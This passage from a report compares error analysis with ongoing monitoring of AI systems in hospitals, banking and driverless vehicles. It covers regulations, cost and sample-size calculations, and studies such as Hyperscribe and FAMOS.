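The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model for loan decisions but not a customer-service chatbot built on a language model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, announced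 a plan to request information about the excluded systems. The request was still only planned in July 2026, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA.

### Road transport

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, links error analysis to monitoring more directly. To follow it, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer then chooses safety performance indicators, each of which tests a claim in that argument by comparing a measurement with a limit.

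One claim might be that the car always stops for a school bus with flashing red lights. The indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped buses. If it exceeds the limit, the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. This method has the same weakness as testing subgroups chosen in advance, because a hazard left out of the safety case has no indicator.

US crash reporting is mandatory but narrower. Under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. An amendment in June 2025 set a five-day deadline for the most serious crashes and allowed monthly reports for lesser ones involving automated driving. Because the order covers only crashes, Waymo's illegal passes of school buses would not trigger a report. The reports also don't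 include the total distance each company's vehicles have driven, so calculating a crash rate requires other data.

### Should hospitals monitor every AI system?

Medical AI ranges from software that outlines organs to systems that warn of sepsis, and monitoring it costs money. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue for monitoring only where unpredictable outputs could cause meaningful harm. They call a system unpredictable if it can give different answers to the same input, either immediately or after a long interval. Predictable or low-risk systems would stay under the ordinary safety rules for medical devices.

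Coleman and Pencina divide the remaining systems into two groups. Systems in the first group have a predictable design but adapt as they analyse new data. They would undergo the manufacturer's original tests again at intervals, less often if the results remained stable. Systems in the second group are unpredictable by design. Hospitals would use electronic health records to monitor these systems' errors, safety events and signs of decline. Hospitals using the same product would pool summary results in a registry, which would send alerts to the manufacturer and the FDA.

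The proposal would save hospitals the cost of preparing new labelled cases by reusing the manufacturer's, and neither side would have to reveal its code or patient records. Coleman and Pencina also argue that expensive duties would favour wealthy hospitals over small ones and could delay useful devices. Even Mayo Clinic's short checks of one model took four data scientists in rotation.

But their definition of unpredictability leaves out many of the failures described in earlier sections. The Adelaide hip system could always give the same answer for the same x-ray and still miss a quarter of the fractures at Stanford. Price takes the broader view that AI performance can vary from place to place and typically declines over time, even if the software never changes.

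The manufacturer's original tests, like a fixed reference set for a model judge, would not reveal such a decline. Coleman and Pencina do allow for extra tests with hospitals' own data, and their registry would compare results between hospitals because local patients and procedures affect performance. That comparison would also be valuable for predictable systems, but Coleman and Pencina's first filter would exclude them.

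It is therefore better to decide what to monitor by the harm a wrong answer could cause than by how random the output is. The FDA's discussion paper and the US banking guidance both come closer to doing this. The banking guidance also keeps some monitoring for minor models, which matters because a hospital can start using a low-risk tool for more serious decisions.

### Is monitoring the vendor's job or the hospital's?

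| Rules or scheme | Who acts | Error analysis | Monitoring | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | Search for harmful biases | Performance throughout the system's life | Yes, but largely postponed |
| FDA rules | Mainly the manufacturer | Tests of planned changes, if there is a plan | Reports of harm and dangerous malfunctions | Reporting only; plans are optional |
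| British device rules | Manufacturer | Investigation of serious incidents | Incidents and their trends | Yes |
| Joint Commission guidance | Hospital | Assessment of risk and bias | Quality after deployment | No |
| ARCH-AI and Assess-AI | Radiology department | Local testing | Performance in practice | No |
| US banking guidance | Bank | Validation, including outlier analysis | Outcomes and changing conditions | No |
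| UL 4600 | Developer | Hazards in the safety case | Safety performance indicators | No |
| US crash reporting | Manufacturer or operator | None | Individual crashes | Yes |

The vendor can change the model and see results from many hospitals, which is the case for making it responsible. But the hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner, and it has the later scans and diagnoses that show whether the AI was right. Awais and Rehman argue that accuracy depends on both the algorithm and the institution using it, so a vendor's own tests cannot establish how well a product works in a particular department.

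They propose a division of labour in which hospitals test the system on local cases before use and monitor it afterwards. Whether a hospital may change the threshold depends on the product's specifications and the hospital's own rules. Retraining the model almost always requires the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review, because otherwise a hospital could turn an authorised device into an untested one.

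Awais and Rehman also suggest minimum checks for departments without data scientists. Before deployment, staff would compare the AI with radiologists or another accepted standard on a representative set of local cases, and check the results for each main scanner and type of care. After deployment, they would count alerts, cases in which radiologists overrule the AI, and unexpected failures, and record changes to scanners and imaging protocols. This requires few enough resources to be realistic, but the proposal comes from an opinion article and is not backed by a trial. It would also miss errors that the radiologist and the AI share.

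Under US banking guidance, a bank remains responsible for validating and monitoring a model it has bought, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. The bank can hire outside experts to do this work but must still oversee them. Large banks have specialist staff for this, whereas many hospitals do not.

The main objection to leaving all the monitoring to hospitals is money. Price says that US health insurance rarely pays for the infrastructure that continuous monitoring needs. Poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it, and richer ones have little incentive to provide it because they gain nothing in particular from sharing what they find. Coleman and Pencina are more optimistic about voluntary action because both sides want to avoid lawsuits. They say a US manufacturer can sometimes escape liability if a doctor knew a device's risks and chose to use it, but they expect this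 defence to fail for complex AI whose risks a doctor cannot fully assess. However, fear of liability has not yet led to much monitoring, and most of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed were doing none.

Article 26 of the AI Act, also among the postponed provisions, requires organisations using a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider, which can then combine reports from many sites. Each hospital still has to act before the provider has a repair ready, so Awais and Rehman want every hospital to name in advance who reviews each system's performance and who has the authority to switch it off.

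## Which failures does each approach catch, and at what cost?

Error analysis is better at finding faults that already exist when someone collects the test cases, and monitoring is better at finding interruptions and later changes. The table compares them on seven kinds of failure. The last column shows whether the evidence comes from live use, from an experiment (including tests on stored patient data) or from reasoning.

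| Failure | What an audit would find | What a monitor would find | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure in a rare subgroup | A pattern among the errors, if the sample contains several | Nothing unusual, unless it tracks that subgroup | Audit: experiment (Adelaide hip x-rays). Monitor: reasoning |
| Wrong operating point at a new site | Too many misses or false alarms on local cases | A gap from the developer's figures, but no change from the site's own first months | Audit: experiment (Stanford hip x-rays). Monitor: reasoning |
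| Broken data feed | Nothing, if the feed breaks after the audit | Fewer runs, or an input that goes missing | Monitor: live use (Mayo Clinic). Audit: reasoning |
| Gradual drift | A difference between two audits, but not when it began | A trend in inputs or calibration | Monitor: live use for inputs (Clalit), experiment for calibration (kidney-injury models). Audit: reasoning |
| Sudden change after an update | New errors, if someone runs both versions on the same cases | A jump in the share of positive answers | Audit: experiment (GPT-4 on radiology questions). Monitor: experiment (mammography software) |
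| Misuse by staff | A mismatch between intended and actual use, if auditors talk to staff | Unusual patterns of use | Monitor: live use (Mayo Clinic). Audit: reasoning |
| Omission in generated text | The missing fact, if reviewers compare the text with its source | Little, because model judges miss most omissions | Both: experiments (AI-written notes) |

An audit can give some warning of trouble at a new site before the system moves there. *Toward universal representations of the living* suggests training a second classifier to predict the hospital or scanner from the system's internal representations. It cites research in which neural networks identified almost perfectly which hospital system a chest x-ray came from, while pneumonia classifiers gave inconsistent results across hospitals. Correct predictions are a reason to test the system on local cases, but they can't replace that testing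 because they show only that the information is present, not that it affects the system's answers.

An audit can also miss misuse if it leaves out the cases staff are not supposed to submit. The Adelaide hip system cannot handle hips with metal implants, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 18,981 such x-rays, more than a quarter of the hip images they had. Software screens them out automatically. If a hospital switched that filter off, the system would give answers on images unlike any it was trained on, and the original test set would contain no examples of them. If the hospital monitored the number of rejected x-rays, it would see the count fall to zero.

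### The hip-fracture failure in numbers

In the Adelaide test, including the six x-rays with abnormal bones or joints raised the system's error rate from 1.8% (7 errors in 394) to 2.5% (10 in 400).

Suppose that a hospital at first sees only ordinary bones and knows that its error rate is 1.78%. Abnormal bones then begin to arrive in the same proportion as in the test set, which raises the overall rate to 2.5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of labelled x-rays is

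$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}900$$

where $p_0$ is 0.0178 and $p_1$ is 0.025. If the hospital also has to estimate the original rate, it needs about 6,300 labelled x-rays from each period. The radiologist in Adelaide noticed the pattern by reading ten errors, although someone first had to establish the right answers for all 400 x-rays.

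The system had this weakness from the start, so if the mix of patients stayed steady, its error rate would be 2.5% in the baseline period and every later one. A test for change would raise an alarm only by chance, 5% of the time, however many x-rays the hospital checked.

Suppose the hospital instead tracks abnormal bones separately and investigates if the system gets at least two of five such x-rays wrong. With a true error rate of 50%, this rule would trigger an investigation 81% of the time. If the system did as well on abnormal bones as on ordinary ones, the rule would trigger one only 0.3% of the time. If abnormal bones were as common as in the test set, the hospital would have to sort through about 330 x-rays to find five, but would need the correct diagnosis for only those five. It must also compare the result with the error rate on ordinary bones, because comparing it with past results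 on abnormal bones would again show no change.

But the true rate may be well below 50%. At 19%, the lower end of the 95% interval, the rule of two in five would detect the problem only 24% of the time. Checking 20 abnormal x-rays and investigating after two errors would raise that to 92%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

What an audit catches also depends on its sample size. If 1.5% of x-rays show abnormal bones and the system gets half of them wrong, a sample of 400 has an 80% chance of containing at least two of these errors. A sample of 100 has only a 17% chance, and even then the reviewer has to notice what the errors have in common.

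These calculations describe the test set, not an emergency department. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues enriched the set with fractures, so half of the x-rays showed one, compared with 14% in practice. At 14% prevalence, they report a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 99.1%, which imply an overall error rate of about 1.5%. A hospital would need to repeat the calculations with its own figures.

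### Both approaches on one system

None of the studies in this or the earlier sections directly compared the two approaches by counting how many known faults each finds in the same system. The closest is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). It covers Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product that turns the audio of a consultation into entries in the patient's record. The team combined expert review, user comments and technical monitoring.

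For the expert review, twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and the team used them to compare seven versions of the software. The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Technical monitoring during these experiments showed that 99.6% of attempts to produce a note succeeded after retries.

Users reported problems that a count of completed notes would not reveal. Of 107 comments over three months of live use, 42 said the software failed to produce the right entries, including treatment plans that were too short. One clinician complained that a plan was a single sentence. Another found that the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

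The expert review had a weakness in the same area, because clinicians found treatment plans hard to turn into scoring criteria. One said the criteria for them tended to be generic. The median score also stayed at about 84% through the first four versions, which changed the prompts, data format and section detection. Yet users reported fewer problems after changes of this kind. Either the criteria missed a real improvement, or users' comments changed for some other reason. The large rise in scores came with newer underlying language models.

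Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December. These are shares of voluntary comments, so they do not measure how often the notes were wrong. Several authors work for Canvas Medical. The study is good evidence that the three sources of information can reveal different problems, but it does not show which finds the most problems for the effort.

Evidence about harm is even weaker, as none of the studies covered so far shows that patients suffer fewer injuries or deaths when a hospital audits or monitors its AI. Large trials of AI in hospitals are possible. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites LungIMPACT, a randomised trial with more than 90,000 chest x-rays at several NHS sites, which tested how using AI to prioritise x-rays affected patients' progress through care. A trial of monitoring could randomly assign hospitals to different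 levels of checking and count harmful errors, but it would probably need many hospitals, because serious harm from any one system should be rare.

### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

FAMOS is a platform for monitoring AI from different vendors. Each hospital processes its own x-rays and shares only summary results, so patient data stay on site. In the 2026 study, researchers tested it at two NHS trusts with two commercial systems that read chest x-rays. They ran 898 old x-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through the platform as if they were new. Results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

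The platform monitored the images, the AI's answers and how often staff agreed with them. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual, and most of these had a real problem, such as poor positioning. But the researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images, so the method was bound to flag almost 10%. They do not report how many of the other 820 images had similar problems, so it is hard to judge how well the flags worked.

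The researchers monitored the AI's answers with CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each chart tested for a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a particular finding. Four charts gave a signal, three for one vendor and one for the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many at once. If there were 40 findings with two charts each, chance alone would produce about four signals.

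To study staff behaviour, the researchers had four readers at each trust accept or reject the AI's answers in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at the first trust. At the second, the odds of accepting an answer rose by about 8% with each session, equivalent to agreement rising from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the AI was right. The researchers could not tell which because they had no ground truth. No individual reader's chart crossed its limit.

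The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers collected the second trust's data too late, so they could report on images and AI answers only for the first trust. A hospital could lose the evidence for an investigation in the same way. The study shows that such a platform can run inside hospitals, but the researchers did not measure costs, staffing, repairs or effects on patients. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

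### Staff time, labels and false alarms

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit at Stanford of two models that identify patients at risk of dying within about a year, so that doctors can discuss the patients' wishes for their care. The audit took 115 hours of work, about three weeks for one person, but was spread over 8 to 10 months. The most common barriers were poor demographic data and lack of access to data.

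The team saved time by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years, instead of waiting to see which patients died. Among hospital patients whose death would not have surprised their doctors, the vendor's model flagged 20% in general medicine and 27% in cancer care, while Stanford's model flagged 69% and 89%. Both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino men whose race the records listed as "Other".

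Quick labels are lower in quality. In earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite, doctors answering this question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who died within a year. The doctors at Stanford could also see the flags from Stanford's own model, which may have biased their answers in that model's favour.

The expert review of Hyperscribe was much larger. It took 919 hours of clinicians' time, including training, and $25,334 in computing. Each set of criteria took a clinician 17.7 minutes to write, which Shah and colleagues value at about $29.50, or $100 an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' time was worth about $92,000, more than three times the computing bill. Most of this is a one-time cost, because the team can reuse the criteria. Testing another version costs about $3,600.

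A simple monitor can take far less time. Mayo Clinic's checks of its palliative-care model took five to ten minutes twice a week, or between 9 and 17 hours a year if nothing goes wrong. But those checks did not measure accuracy, which requires labels. If a radiologist needs two minutes for each x-ray, checking 200 a month, as in the earlier control-chart example, would take 80 hours a year, not much less than Stanford's whole audit.

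Liu and colleagues point out that UK screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease routinely monitor the accuracy of human readers, which is uncommon elsewhere in medicine. These programmes could probably extend their checks to AI more cheaply than other departments could set up new ones.

False alarms also take up staff time. The laboratory in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* investigated 26 alerts from 874 samples in six months, or about one a week. It would have declared a drift only if at least five samples had deviated in the same direction on the same day. This rule limits false alarms, but the laboratory averaged fewer than seven samples per working day, so a fault affecting one sample in three would probably not have triggered the rule.

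### How many hospitals evaluate their AI?

Among US hospitals that use machine learning in their record systems, the share that reported evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% reported evaluating or monitoring models after putting them into use.

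These figures are self-reported by hospitals and give little indication of how good the checks were. A hospital could answer yes whether it ran a full subgroup analysis or compared a few dozen cases with the vendor's claims. The figures also predate a rapid increase in the use of generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals reported using generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from consultations.

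Hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses the survey listed. Stanford's audit of two models took about 58 hours per model. At that rate, auditing one model for each of 9.4 uses would take about 540 hours, or three months of full-time work.

Budgets for this work appear small. According to Advisory Board (2025), Black Book Research surveyed 182 hospital leaders and found that the median hospital had allocated 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget to AI governance and safety. The share was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Because this is a market-research survey, the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the national figures, but the gap between large and small hospitals is plausible.

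### Using audits and monitors together

A hospital can spend less on auditing and monitoring by using the results of one to direct the other. An audit can establish which subgroups to track, what error rate to expect and how bad a result should be before the hospital stops using the system. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the rate of harmful errors found before deployment to decide how closely to monitor the system afterwards.

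An audit can also show which outputs a monitor should count. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* reports a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 86.5% for a newer system. Both figures exclude the 52 of 539 patients for whom the AI gave a doubtful answer. If an update doubled the number of doubtful answers, sensitivity and specificity could stay the same while doctors had many more cases to resolve. A hospital using such a system should therefore also track the share of doubtful answers.

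Auditors can also use an alarm to choose which cases to read. Mayo Clinic's team did this when it compared failed scans with successful ones and traced many of the failures to new scanners. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that automates part of the search. SHIFT first looks for a subgroup on which the model's performance has fallen by an unacceptable amount. If it finds one, it tests whether a change in particular variables can explain the fall. In experiments on real data, it found subgroups that people could interpret and identified repairs that reduced the loss.

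A constant failure may never cause an alarm, so a hospital needs audits at set times as well as after alarms. The scheduled audits should use a random sample of cases, including some that the monitor did not flag. *Toward universal representations of the living* proposes repeating the main measurements on successive periods of data, including calibration, the number of alerts and whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm. When an audit finds a new failure, the hospital can add the affected subgroup to the monitor and check whether the repair lasts.
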